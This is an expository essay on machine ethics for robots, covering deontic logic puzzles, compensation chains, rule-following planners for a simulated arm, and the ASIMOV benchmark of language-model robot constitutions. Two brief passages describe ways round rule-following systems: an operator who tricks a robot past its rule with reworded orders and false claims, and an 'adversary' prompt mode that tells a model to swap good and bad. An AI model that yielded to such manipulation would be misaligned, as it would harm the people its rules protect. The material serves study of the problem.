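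They also ask what happens when the ethicists disagree. The Andersons reply that a machine should not be allowed to decide such cases. Hooker and Kim answer that not choosing is itself a choice. S5 supports this, since a robot that stays at its station because the experts disagree incurs a cost of 8, the second highest in the table.

Their other objection concerns autonomy. A company might give false testimony against an innocent manager and send her to prison because this will calm the media and raise the share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one unit, violating her autonomy must score −10,001 to rule out the false testimony. With only one shareholder, −2 is enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people stand to profit.

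That is a fair objection to any method that adds up benefits across people, and it restates the price objection. It is less clearly fair to the Andersons' program, because the principle it learned uses thresholds and no sum. A threshold such as "any violation of the duty to avoid harm" stays the same however many people benefit. But the scores compared with the threshold still come from people's judgement, and so does the line between a severe violation and a mild one.

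Hooker and Kim want to replace intuition with a Kantian test of consistency. An agent's reasons for an action must remain good reasons if everyone who has them acts the same way. Someone who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails the test, because if everyone with those reasons did the same, shops would lock up their watches and he could no longer get away with it. The test doesn't require a survey of ethicists, but plans can only pass or fail it. If all four of the robot's options in S5 failed, the test would not rank them.

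## Duties that arise after a rule has been broken

When every action breaks a rule, weights can determine which rule the robot breaks, but the robot may then have further duties. If the ward robot goes to an isolated bed, it breaks W2, and W5 then requires it to disinfect. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning a duty that takes effect because another duty has been violated. Another example is a robot arm's duty to leave a forbidden area it has entered.

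W5 is a contrary-to-duty obligation when W2 takes priority over W1 and the robot answers the alarm anyway, or when the robot visits an isolated bed without an alarm. If the hospital has ranked W1 above W2, the robot breaks no rule by answering the alarm in S3, so disinfecting afterwards is an ordinary duty.

### Why permitted actions are not enough

In standard deontic logic, the acceptable worlds determine what is obligatory. In all of the ward's acceptable worlds, the robot has kept away from isolated beds and so does not need to disinfect. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* adds that once someone has violated a duty, the situation remains less than ideal even if they then do what the violation calls for. Because the robot has broken W2 whether it disinfects or carries the infection to bed 2, a program that only separates acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones cannot rank disinfecting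 as better.

The two-step procedure from earlier does better because it labels single actions. Once the visit is over, W5 labels disinfecting obligatory, no rule forbids it, and step 1 returns it. But this works only because disinfecting comes after the visit. If the second duty concerns how to carry out the forbidden act, the procedure cannot use that duty, because it returns only permitted actions.

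Bringsjord and colleagues concede this limitation of their two conditions. A robot that takes only permissible actions never creates an immoral situation, so the conditions suit a robot in a "pristine" environment. But the people working with robots will fail even if the robots never do. For example, if a porter pushes the ward robot into an isolated bay to clear the corridor, the robot has to disinfect even though it has done nothing forbidden.

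Testers can also miss these duties, because a well-behaved robot rarely reaches the situations where they apply. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to ensure that someone places an order next. To check a duty of this form in a simulation, the researchers forced the agent to violate its main duty, then verified that the second duty held in the resulting state. A similar test on the ward would start with the robot already at an isolated bed.

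### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that such duties are hard to express in standard deontic logic. His example was about going to help one's neighbours. Bringsjord and colleagues retell it with a surgeon called Jones. Here s stands for "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and t stands for "Jones tells the patient he will perform it".

| Line | Formula | Reason |
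|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(s) | Jones ought to operate. |
| 2 | O(s → t) | It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient. |
| 3 | ¬s → O(¬t) | If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. |
| 4 | ¬s | He does not operate. |
| 5 | O(s) → O(t) | axiom K, from line 2 |
| 6 | O(t) | modus ponens, from lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O(¬t) | modus ponens, from lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O(¬t) | axiom D, from line 6 |

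Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, even though the four starting sentences are not odd. Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that such a case has occurred in some hospital.

Line 7 is right, since Jones should not promise the patient an operation that will not happen. A robot's reasoner therefore has to block line 6, which derives a duty to tell the patient from a duty to operate that Jones will not fulfil. But the reasoner should allow line 6 while Jones can still operate, because he should then plan both to operate and to tell the patient. Suppose the ward robot ought to announce its visit whenever it answers an alarm, and ought not to announce a visit it will not make. In S1 it should plan to announce itself and go to bed 1. If its wheels then jam, a reasoner that still followed the reasoning in line 6 would have it announce a visit it could not make.

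Rewriting line 2 or line 3 removes the contradiction but makes the rewritten line redundant, although each of the four sentences seems to provide separate information. If line 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from line 1 by closure under consequence, and Jones no longer has a duty to keep quiet. If line 2 becomes s → O(t), it follows from line 4, because classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its condition is false.

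*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires the obligations a program derives to be consistent with the facts. If Jones does not operate, the program should not derive a duty to operate, and line 6 disappears too. This gives the right advice about what to tell the patient. But a program that kept only the derived obligations would have no record that Jones had failed to do his duty.

Another response is to attach times to duties. Once Jones has failed to operate, the duty to operate lapses and the duty not to tell the patient begins. This suits W2 and W5, because the visit comes before the disinfecting. But Kowalski and Satoh report in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* an objection by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot that attaching times does not help when nothing changes between the violation and the second duty.

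### The gentle murder and the vase

James Forrester's 1984 puzzle involves a duty that arises when a rule is broken. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently, and Smith does murder Jones. Claßen and Delgrande suggest a household version in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*. A robot is forbidden to touch a precious vase, but if it cannot avoid moving the vase, it must move it gently.

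Let v stand for "the robot touches the vase", m for "the robot moves the vase" and g for "the robot moves the vase gently". The designer stipulates that nobody can move a vase gently without touching it.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(¬v) | The robot ought not to touch the vase. |
| 2 | m → O(g) | If it moves the vase, it ought to do so gently. |
| 3 | m | It moves the vase. |
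| 4 | g → v | Moving the vase gently involves touching it. |
| 5 | O(g) | modus ponens, from lines 2 and 3 |
| 6 | O(g) → O(v) | closure under consequence, from line 4 |
| 7 | O(v) | modus ponens, from lines 5 and 6 |

The robot therefore ought to touch the vase, which contradicts line 1 under axiom D. In Forrester's version, the conclusion is that Smith ought to murder Jones. Line 6 is the step to reject, because it turns an unavoidable part of the gentle act into a separate duty. Timing cannot separate the two duties, because the robot touches the vase while moving it gently.

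One logician called this "the deepest paradox of all". Delgrande replies that common sense can resolve it easily if we ask instead what is best given that Smith is going to kill Jones. The best outcome still available is that he does it gently, and this does not imply that killing is good. The three repairs below all use a version of this idea.

### Ranking situations from best to worst

A conditional or "dyadic" obligation, written O(q/p), means that q holds in the best situations where p holds. For the surgeon, O(t/s) means that he tells the patient in the best situations where he operates. It does not imply a duty to tell the patient when he does not operate, so it does not conflict with O(¬t/¬s), the duty not to tell the patient in that case.

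A program needs a ranking to find the best situations. Claßen and Delgrande compute one from the rules. For the vase, the method works as follows:

1. Start with both rules. Any action that obeys both has rank 0, the best.
2. Keep only the rules whose conditions the robot cannot meet while obeying all the rules on the list. The robot cannot move the vase without touching it, so the rule about gentleness stays and the ban on touching goes.
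3. Any other action that obeys the remaining rule has rank 1.
4. The rule about gentleness does not conflict with itself, so the list is now empty, and all other actions have rank 2.

The same method ranks plans on the ward, with W2 in place of the ban on touching and W5 in place of the rule about gentleness.

| Rank | The vase | An isolated bed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | leave it alone | keep away |
| 1 | move it gently | go there, then disinfect |
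| 2 | move it roughly | go there, then do something else |

After a visit, the robot can no longer reach rank 0, so it disinfects to reach rank 1, the best rank still available. It never has to derive a duty to have made the visit.

This version of the method requires the second action to follow immediately. If the disinfecting station were at the end of the corridor, a robot that drove there first would count as having failed to disinfect. In a later paper, Claßen and Delgrande add a simple notion of intention, so a rule can refer to an action the agent has committed to perform later.

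A robot that saw only the rank of an action also could not tell whether it had broken a rule or followed an exception. Claßen and Delgrande give the example of a rule against eating with one's hands, with an exception for pizza. Eating pizza with one's hands breaks no rule but still gets rank 1, so the ranking implies that one ought not to eat pizza at all. They acknowledge that this may be undesirable.

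Delgrande's method ignores a rule when a more specific one overrides it, so eating pizza by hand is not a violation. But a program can then wrongly treat a contrary-to-duty obligation as an exception. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) discusses whether a white fence is a violation or an exception when one rule forbids fences and another requires any fence to be white. In Delgrande's treatment of the murder, "do not kill" and "be gentle" are compatible conclusions, so the gentleness rule does not override the ban. If the designer instead wrote "kill gently" as a single term and stipulated that a gentle killing is a killing, the two conclusions would contradict each other. The gentleness rule has the more specific condition, so by Delgrande's definition it would override the ban, and gentle murder would break no rule. W2 and W5 avoid this problem because a robot can disinfect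 without going near an isolated bed.

### Chains of compensation

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, combine the two duties in one rule. They write a ⊗ b for "a is obligatory, and if it does not happen, b is obligatory and makes up for the failure". On the ward, W2 and W5 become:

isolated ⇒O ¬go ⊗ disinfect

The arrow comes from defeasible deontic logic. The order matters, unlike in an ordinary "a or b", because the hospital prefers the robot to keep away. The hospital could lengthen the chain by adding "⊗ go out of service" for a robot that has made the visit and then failed to disinfect.

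A program reads the chain from left to right, so it first derives the duty to keep away. If the robot goes to the bed, the program also derives the duty to disinfect, without cancelling the first duty. If the robot then disinfects, it has violated the first duty but fulfilled the second, which Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2016) describe in *Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations* as not ideal but still compliant with the norm.

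The chain also avoids the unwanted conclusion about the vase. In the basic logic, a program can replace what is obligatory only with something logically equivalent. "The robot moves the vase gently" implies "the robot touches the vase", but the two are not equivalent, so the program cannot derive line 6. This has the usual drawback of giving up closure under consequence. *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) shows that a substantial part of the logic of these chains translates into classical modal logic.

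In S3, if the hospital ranks W1 above W2, the robot has no duty to keep away from bed 1, and it goes there. Governatori and colleagues describe two versions of the step from the first duty to the second. In one, disinfecting becomes obligatory once the robot has gone to the bed. In the other, the robot must also have had a duty to keep away. Since W1 has overridden that duty, the chain in this second version does not require the robot to disinfect, and the robot could carry the infection from bed 1 to bed 2.

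The stricter version makes sense for penalties, since nobody should pay a fine without having broken a rule. But disinfecting is necessary whether or not the visit was justified, so the original W5 correctly applies after any visit to an isolated bed.

### Obligations as goals

Kowalski and Satoh use abductive logic programming instead of a logical operator for obligation. In this method, a program searches for assumptions, here mainly actions, that make a set of goals true. The program starts with a description of the world, the goals, a list of possible actions and an order of preference among the outcomes, and it looks for the most preferred outcome that satisfies all the goals.

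In the murder case, the goal is that if Smith kills, he kills gently, and the program ranks outcomes without killing higher. With no other information, the best outcome is that Smith kills nobody. Once the program is given the fact that he does kill, the only outcome that satisfies the goal is a gentle killing. In Chisholm's example, the goals are that if Jones goes to help his neighbours, he tells them he is coming, and if he stays away, he does not. The program ranks outcomes in which he goes higher. When it is given the fact that he is not going, it removes going from the list of actions, and in the best remaining outcome he does not tell them he is coming.

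On the ward, the goal would require the robot to disinfect if it goes to an isolated bed, with a preference for never going. The robot therefore stays away if it can, and disinfects if it has already been there. The designer must also specify that it disinfects after the visit. Otherwise the robot could satisfy the goal by disinfecting beforehand and then carry the infection out of the room.

If the robot has visited the bed and run out of disinfectant, it cannot satisfy the goal at all. Kowalski and Satoh's simpler version of the murder case has the same problem once the program includes the fact that Smith has killed violently. They solve it by adding a severe penalty as a less preferred alternative. The hospital could similarly change the goal to "disinfect or go out of service" and rank going out of service lower. Going out of service would then act as a third link in a compensation chain.

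The program can also stop before it finds the best outcome. Kowalski and Satoh consider this essential in practice, since a search may take too long. But a robot that ran out of time might accept a plan to go to the bed and disinfect, even though a slightly longer search would have found a way to avoid the visit.

### When a repair becomes a fee

A planner may treat "forbidden, but if you do it, repair the damage" as permission to act for a fee. Suppose that no alarm is sounding, bed 2 is isolated and the staff want linen from it. The robot could collect the linen and then disinfect, much as a driver pays for parking. This is the same worry as treating weights as prices, except that the price is now an action. Each of the three repairs includes a way to distinguish the rule from a fee, but the robot's planner has to use it.

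When situations are ranked, disinfecting keeps the visit at rank 1 instead of rank 2 but cannot bring it back to rank 0. Claßen and Delgrande add up the ranks over a whole plan, and there is "no way of undoing a bad act". A driver who has paid for parking owes nothing more, but the robot's total stays above zero. A total above zero does not rule a plan out, because the planner looks for the lowest total among plans that complete the task. If the only linen is at bed 2, every successful plan includes the visit, so the robot goes. To prevent this, the designer has to let the robot abandon the errand. Adding ranks also allows trade-offs, since moving the vase gently twice has the same total as moving it roughly once.

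The prohibition can easily disappear in a compensation chain. If visiting the bed and then disinfecting is a legal outcome, the usual semantics counts it among the acceptable worlds. Going to the bed is then permitted, and W2 only makes disinfecting a condition of the visit. Governatori and colleagues designed their semantics to avoid this result by deriving obligations from norms, not from what happens in all acceptable worlds. The duty to keep away therefore still holds after the robot has disinfected, and a program can report that the robot broke it.

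That is an improvement, but a planner that checks only whether a plan complies with the chain will still accept going and disinfecting. Governatori and Rotolo say that someone subject to such a norm can read it as "do x or you will be sanctioned", with two acceptable options, one better than the other. If the hospital does not want to suggest that disinfecting makes up for the visit, it can keep W2 and W5 as separate rules. The robot must then disinfect, but its violation of W2 remains uncompensated. The hospital would also have to leave out the inference rule in the 2006 logic that automatically combines such pairs into chains.

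The goal-based approach comes closest to treating the repair as a fee. Kowalski and Satoh rewrite a library's ban on keeping overdue books as a goal that the borrower returns the book or is liable to a fine. They say the preferable option "depends on the agent and the circumstances". Only the order of preference makes keeping the book worse than returning it. If the ward robot's order puts avoiding isolated beds above everything else, delivering linen can never justify a visit to one, though it may if the order also gives weight to finished errands.

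The goal-based program can also give a misleading report after the visit. Kowalski and Satoh count something as obligatory if it is true in all the best outcomes. Once the robot has been at bed 2, every remaining outcome includes the visit, so the program would list the visit as obligatory. Kowalski and Satoh accept such results because the robot does not have to bring about what has already happened. But a nurse who read the list would think the robot had been obliged to go, so the program needs a separate record of violations.

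The designer can prevent the planner from ever choosing to visit an isolated bed by making W2 a hard constraint, which Kowalski and Satoh allow for rules that nobody may break. But if a porter pushed the robot into the isolated bay, no set of actions could satisfy its goals, and the program could not derive the robot's duty to disinfect.

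## From the wording of a rule to a label on a movement

W2 forbids the ward robot from going to an isolated bed, but the robot's motors receive commands such as "drive forward four metres". To label that movement as forbidden under W2, a program first has to work out that bed 1 is four metres ahead and that bed 1 is isolated. The methods so far don't include this step, because each starts from a list of actions already described in the words of the rules.

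In S3, the same four-metre movement fits several descriptions. It is obligatory under W1 as "answering the alarm", forbidden under W2 as "entering isolation", and has no label as "driving forward". If the program stored only the first description, W2 would never apply, however highly the hospital had ranked or weighted it.

### Working out what a movement does

Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, imagines a robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans unless the tower belongs to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else, who is away. When the operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower, it refuses. The operator then orders it to turn to face the tower and go straight, and the robot drives into the cans. It had the right rule and the right facts about ownership, but nothing in its program connected "go straight" with "knock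 down".

The programmer could add that going straight destroys any tower directly in front of the robot, but this could miss cases where the red tower is hidden behind another one or a neighbouring tower topples onto it. If the robot can also throw things or move towers, the programmer has to foresee many more ways of breaking the same rule. Scheutz and Malle dealt with part of this problem by letting designers forbid states as well as actions, though their robot still has to work out which states an action leads to.

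A robot that searched through every way an order might lead to a violation, however, could become too slow to be useful. Briggs connects this with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which effects of an action matter without examining all the ones that don't.

The facts can be wrong too, and people may supply false ones deliberately. In Briggs's story, the operator claims that the robot's sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. When a later version of the robot trusts its sensor instead, the operator claims that the owner has given him the tower. A third version stops believing anyone who has given it a forbidden order, so a user who has merely confused two towers can't correct the mistake. Briggs suggests that the robot should first tell the operator the consequence, for instance that going straight will knock down the red tower, and ask whether he still wants it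 to go. The ward robot could do the same if a porter sent it to fetch a trolley from beside bed 1. But if the porter replied that bed 1 was no longer isolated, the robot would still have to decide whether to believe him, and that decision would determine whether W2 applied.

### Labelling steps or whole plans

The designer also has to decide whether the program should label single steps or whole plans. Suppose the robot plans to drive to the linen store, load clean sheets and take them to bed 2 through the isolation area around bed 1. If the program labels one step at a time, the first two steps pass, and the robot discovers the problem when it is already carrying the sheets. If the program labels the whole plan, it can reject the route before the robot sets off.

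A step's label may also depend on what came before it. Going to bed 2 is harmless if the robot has come from its station, but if it has just left an isolated bed, W5 requires it to disinfect first. A program that labels steps can handle this by keeping a record of the past, but it still can't predict a dead end like the one in Neufeld's example of the car on a one-way street.

Planning further ahead takes longer because there are more plans to check. With four actions to choose from at each step, there are 4³ = 64 plans of three steps and 4⁶ = 4,096 plans of six. A plan's label also depends on predictions that may be wrong, since an alarm may sound or a door may close before the robot reaches the last step. As a compromise, robots commonly plan a few steps ahead, carry out only the first, and then plan again from their new situation.

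The designer must then specify how the labels of the steps combine. One forbidden step could make the whole plan forbidden, or the plan's violations could add up to a penalty. Waldner and colleagues tried both methods with their simulated robot arm.

### The arm, the cube and the forbidden cell

The arm pushes a cube 9 cm wide across a grid of three by three cells, each 13.3 cm wide. In each of eight tasks, the cube starts in one of the outer cells and has to reach the cell directly opposite. The straight line to the goal runs through the centre cell, which is off-limits at first. A coloured sign changes which rules apply, and two yellow cells are checkpoints. If the cube reaches a checkpoint without having been in the centre, the sign turns green and the cube is allowed to enter the centre.

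The laws carry the numbers R1 to R11, but there is no R6, and two additional entries bring the total to twelve.

| Law | Content |
|---|---|
| R1 | The cube must stay on the grid. |
| R2 | The cube must stay out of the centre cell. |
| R3 | Under a red sign, the cube must be in the centre cell. |
| R4 | Under a green sign, the cube may be in the centre cell. This overrides R2 and R10. |
| R5 | Under a yellow sign, the cube must go to a yellow cell. |
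| R5b | A cube that occupies one of the yellow cells counts as being in a yellow cell. |
| R7 | When the cube reaches a yellow cell under a yellow sign, the sign turns green. |
| R7b | If the cube has already visited the centre, the sign turns red instead. This overrides R7. |
| R8 | If the cube may move, it must go to its goal cell. |
| R9 | If the cube may be in the centre and may also stay out of it, it must not move. |
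| R10 | The cube must stay out of the centre, and if it is there, it must leave. |
| R11 | Under a white sign, the cube must return to the cell where it started. |

R5b, R7 and R7b impose no duties. R5b links a position on the grid to the words of R5, the kind of link Briggs's robot lacked. R10 uses the compensation operator, so the duty to leave takes effect when the cube is in the forbidden cell.

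The planner receives a camera image and the state of the arm's joints, but not the cube's position. A neural network called a world model predicts the scene after a possible push, and a second trained component, a probe, reads the cube's position from that prediction. The legal reasoner checks this position, and if it is illegal, the push gets a violation flag. The planner builds a tree of plans up to three pushes long, executes the first push of the plan it selects, and starts again.

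Waldner and colleagues compared three agents that share all of this and differ only in how they use the flag:

- The "realistic" agent ignores the law and picks the plan that leaves the cube nearest its goal.
- The "social" agent discards every flagged push while it is building the tree.
- The "deviant" agent keeps flagged pushes but adds 6.7 cm, half the width of a cell, to a plan's remaining distance for each one.

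The deviant agent therefore weighs a violation against distance from the goal. A lawful plan that ends 10 cm from the goal has a total penalty of 10. A plan with one violation that ends 2 cm from the goal has a total penalty of 2 + 6.7 = 8.7, so the agent chooses the plan with the violation.

### What the three agents did

Each agent attempted every task in 50 variations, which makes 400 runs. A run succeeded if the cube's centre reached the goal cell. The last column shows how often the agent obeyed R2 for the whole run, with no part of the cube in the centre cell while R2 forbade it.

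| Agent | Reached the goal | Obeyed R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Social | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Deviant | 95.8% | 44.8% |

The social agent obeyed the full set of laws in 64.7% of its runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. The legal layer clearly changed what the arm did. When the social agent could move the cube into the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time if R2 closed the centre and 53.5% of the time if R4 opened it.

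The social agent's low success rate comes largely from a single law. If the cube enters the centre before checking in, the checkpoint turns the sign red. R3 then requires the cube to be in the centre while R2 requires it to stay out, and neither rule has priority. Waldner and colleagues explain that these obligations give rise to weak permissions, so the cube is permitted to be in the centre and also permitted to stay out. R9 turns these permissions into a duty not to move, and the arm stops moving.

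If R9 counted everything that is not forbidden as permitted, it would also freeze the arm under a green sign, when no law requires the cube to enter the centre or to avoid it. R9 is meant to detect a conflict, but it would then treat a free choice as a conflict.

The social agent kept still on all 1,311 occasions when R9 was in force. The deviant agent did so on 215 of 568 occasions, and the realistic agent on none of 523. Keeping still is a cautious response to contradictory laws when the object is a cube on a table, but in S3 the ward robot would do better to call the nurse, as the similar rule for unranked conflicts requires.

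### Changing the law during a run

In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added R11 at the third time step and forced the sign to turn white. The cube then had to return to its starting cell, and it lost any permission to be in the centre that it had under a green sign.

In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre at that moment. In 112 of these, it had been there legally under a green sign and was now in violation without having moved. R10 then required it to leave, and in 114 of the 152 runs it was in a legal cell by the next time step. The cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs (82.3%).

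The same situation would arise in a hospital if the infection-control team isolated bed 1 while the robot was standing beside it. Like the robot that a porter pushed into an isolated bay, this robot would have done nothing forbidden but would still need a rule such as R10.

### When the robot is wrong about where things are

The social agent discards every push that it predicts will break the law, but it still broke the law in more than a third of its runs. To find out why, Waldner and colleagues ran an "oracle" that used the same laws and planner but took the cube's true positions from the simulator. The oracle obeyed the law in 93% of its runs, 28.3 percentage points more than the social agent. The researchers attribute the gap to perception and prediction rather than the logic.

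On average, the predicted position was 3.1 cm from the true one. A 9 cm cube in the middle of a 13.3 cm cell has only about 2.2 cm to spare on each side, so an average error is enough to push an edge over the cell's boundary. One error in ten was larger than about half a cell, and one in a hundred was larger than 19 cm, more than a whole cell.

False facts also led the program to impose duties that did not apply. It ordered the social agent to leave the centre 129 times under R10, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. The agent then spent effort repairing a violation it had not committed, and the abidance rate does not include that effort. On the ward, a robot that wrongly located itself inside the isolation area would go off to disinfect while a patient waited.

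The best remedy in the experiment was a safety margin. When the social agent treated the cube as if it extended 4 cm further in every direction, its abidance rose from 64.7% to 88.7%. It also succeeded more often, presumably because fewer accidents turned the sign red. There is little room for a larger margin. The cube and a 4 cm margin on the side facing the centre already take up 13 of the cell's 13.3 cm, so with a much larger margin, a cube in a cell beside the centre would have to stick out over the edge of the grid. Waldner and colleagues leave finding the best margin size to future work, and acknowledge that a margin does not deal with the rare errors of more than a cell.

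### Four readings of one prohibition

Even a rule as simple as R2, "the cube must stay out of the centre cell", leaves open what counts as being in the cell. The cube could count as in when its midpoint is inside, or as soon as any part of it crosses the line. The program could check the cube's position only when the planner observes the scene, with the cube at rest, or along the whole path in between. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under all four combinations.

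| What counts as entering the centre | Realistic | Social | Deviant |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cube's midpoint, at rest | 35.2% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| any part of the cube, at rest | 13.0% | 83.3% | 49.7% |
| the cube's midpoint, anywhere on the path | 13.8% | 94.8% | 55.7% |
| any part of the cube, anywhere on the path | 11.3% | 65.5% | 44.8% |

The social agent almost always obeys the law in the first row but breaks it in a third of its runs in the last, although its movements are identical. The table shows only how the scoring changes, because nobody reran the agents under the other readings. An agent that had planned using the cube's midpoint would probably have cut the corners more closely.

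All four readings fit the wording of R2, and the logic provides no way to choose among them because "in the centre cell" is given to it as a fact. W2 leaves a similar question open. If the robot's wheels stop outside the line on the floor and its arm reaches across to the patient, a position sensor in the base would indicate that the robot has not gone to the isolated bed. The infection-control team would say that it has, because they care about contact. In practice an engineer makes this choice while writing the software, perhaps without asking the team. Waldner and colleagues recommend that every rule come with the measurement its drafters had in mind, so that others can examine the choice.

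The reasoning took only 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds. The experiment was simple, though. It used one simulated arm and a cube that could not rotate, and the sign always changed colour according to the cube's true position. A checkpoint on a real ward would have to rely on sensors.

### Rules that a language model reads

R5b connects one kind of position with one phrase, and a hospital would need many such links. Another approach leaves the rules in English and has a language model decide whether an action falls under them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They call the list of rules a constitution and put its full text at the beginning of the model's prompt. They recall that roboticists said in 2009 that they could not program Asimov's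 laws because the laws are in English.

People can write a constitution by hand, but Sermanet and colleagues mostly had models generate them from examples:

1. A model that handles both images and text looks at a photograph of an ordinary home or office and proposes a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table.
2. An image generator makes the change.
3. The first model invents contexts for the new picture, instructions that would be good or bad in each context, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. One such rule is never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.
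4. A merging program goes through thousands of these rules and adds one to the constitution only if it is not already covered and does not introduce an ethical conflict.
5. In some versions, a model then looks for a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, and amends the rule to deal with it.

Asimov's First Law seems to forbid a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. In one example of an amendment, the law instead requires the robot to minimise harm.

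The right label depends on the contexts in the third step. Picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg is reasonable for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. A formal rule would need a condition for every such difference, while a language model can often infer the difference from a sentence about the robot's job.

### How the model judges an action

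To judge an action, the model receives the constitution, a description of the context (usually an image), and a proposed instruction. It then judges whether the instruction violates the constitution, answering true or false. It can also give a reason, cite the rule, and suggest a correction. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro classed an instruction to leave a kitchen with the stove on as a violation, cited a rule about fire hazards, and proposed turning off the stove first.

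The ASIMOV benchmark, which Sermanet and colleagues released with the paper, measures how often such answers agree with human judgements about whether an instruction is undesirable. Its questions come from edited photographs, reports of injuries treated in American hospitals, and invented dilemmas, some based on science fiction. The questions are about pictures and text, so the scores measure how well a model labels actions, not how well a robot behaves.

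Sermanet and colleagues asked the questions in two modes. In the normal mode, the model just answered. In the "adversary" mode, the prompt also told it to swap its ideas of good and bad, but to strictly follow its constitution if it had one. The table gives some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
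| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is far above that of a model without rules, but most of the difference comes from the adversary mode. In the normal mode the improvement is about four percentage points. Even that comparison slightly favours the constitutions, because a model without one has to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction is undesirable. The best-scoring constitution is about 298,000 characters long, far more than a nurse could check.

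In the normal mode, some very short constitutions did as well as the long ones. The three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, and a two-line text about a good person, amended once, scored 88.8%. Texts this short contain almost nothing about stoves or chainsaws, so nearly all of the judgement must have come from the model. Sermanet and colleagues make a similar point. The long constitutions were useful when the model's own judgement was unreliable. If a model has swapped good and bad, that changes how it interprets "do no harm" but not how it interprets a rule against leaving a fenced area.

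### The ranking and the default in a constitution

The permissive default is implicit in the yes-or-no question. If the constitution does not cover an instruction, the instruction does not violate it, and the robot may go ahead. The question also turns the constitution into a filter, and filters are usually weak at enforcing duties to act, although some of the generated rules impose such duties, such as reporting hazards. If the ward robot's planner proposed fetching linen in S1, a model might well object that an alarm was sounding, but only if the description of the context mentioned the alarm.

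Conflicts are harder to find than in a formal rulebook. One generated constitution requires the robot to obtain consent before performing any action, but another of its rules tells the robot not to hesitate to activate emergency systems. A patient who has stopped breathing cannot consent, so the robot would break the first rule by raising the alarm and the second by waiting. A model that applied the text literally would have to reject both options, and the robot would then do whatever its designer had programmed it to do after a rejection. A sensible model would raise the alarm, ranking the second rule above the first, but the hospital could not have known this ranking beforehand because it was not written down.

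Some constitutions partly rank their rules. The one discussed above puts other people's safety above the robot's own goals, and Asimov's laws set priorities through their "unless" clauses. But Sermanet and colleagues concede that a constitution assembled from separate rules may contain conflicts despite the merging program, and they leave detecting and resolving them to future work. Another difficulty is that repeated amendment tends to make the rules general and similar to one another.

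The labels also depend on which model applies the rules. On the questions about injuries, agreement with people was 87.6% when Gemini 1.5 Pro applied Asimov's laws and 92.0% when GPT-4 Turbo did. A program for defeasible logic always returns the same verdict from the same rules, ranking and facts. The hospital could run all 32 combinations of alarms, isolation and time of day through such a program and know the outcome for each. It could also test a language model on them, but the results would hold only for that model and that wording, and a new version of the model would need testing again.

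The language model clearly covers more situations. W2 applies only if a person or system has recorded that a bed is isolated, whereas a model that reads images might recognise the warning notice on the door. Formal filters can also miss dangers that nobody wrote down. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that filters based on formal logic catch explicit hazards but abort the task when they intervene. They struggle when the instruction sounds harmless and the danger appears only as the household changes.

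That breadth comes with mistakes about what a rule covers. In a live demonstration over a video call, the model rejected cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile, and cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. One generated rule forbade the robot to touch door handles without adult supervision, which would make most robots useless but might suit some healthcare settings. The researchers therefore want people to review and edit every constitution for the place where the robot will work. For example, a factory might make its robots freeze when people are around, while a hospital needs robots that can work close to patients.

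### Later versions of the benchmark

Google DeepMind has also trained its reasoning models for robots on such questions, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025). This training may improve a model's labels, but a ward manager can't open the model and delete a rule about door handles. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes such judgements as one layer of a larger system, with separate low-level mechanisms for tasks such as avoiding collisions.

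*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which comes closer to the problem of applying a rule to a movement. One part gives the model a picture and a limit on what the robot may do. For example, each arm can carry up to 10 kg, objects between 10 and 20 kg need both arms, and the robot must not lift anything heavier. The model has to point to the objects the robot may lift. The rule is precise, but to apply it the model has to estimate weights from a photograph.

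The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They did much better at recognising danger in written descriptions, where the three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how a particular action would change the danger was 74%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are more useful for showing a pattern than for estimating current performance. The models did well at recognising hazards in general but were worse at judging a particular action in a particular scene.

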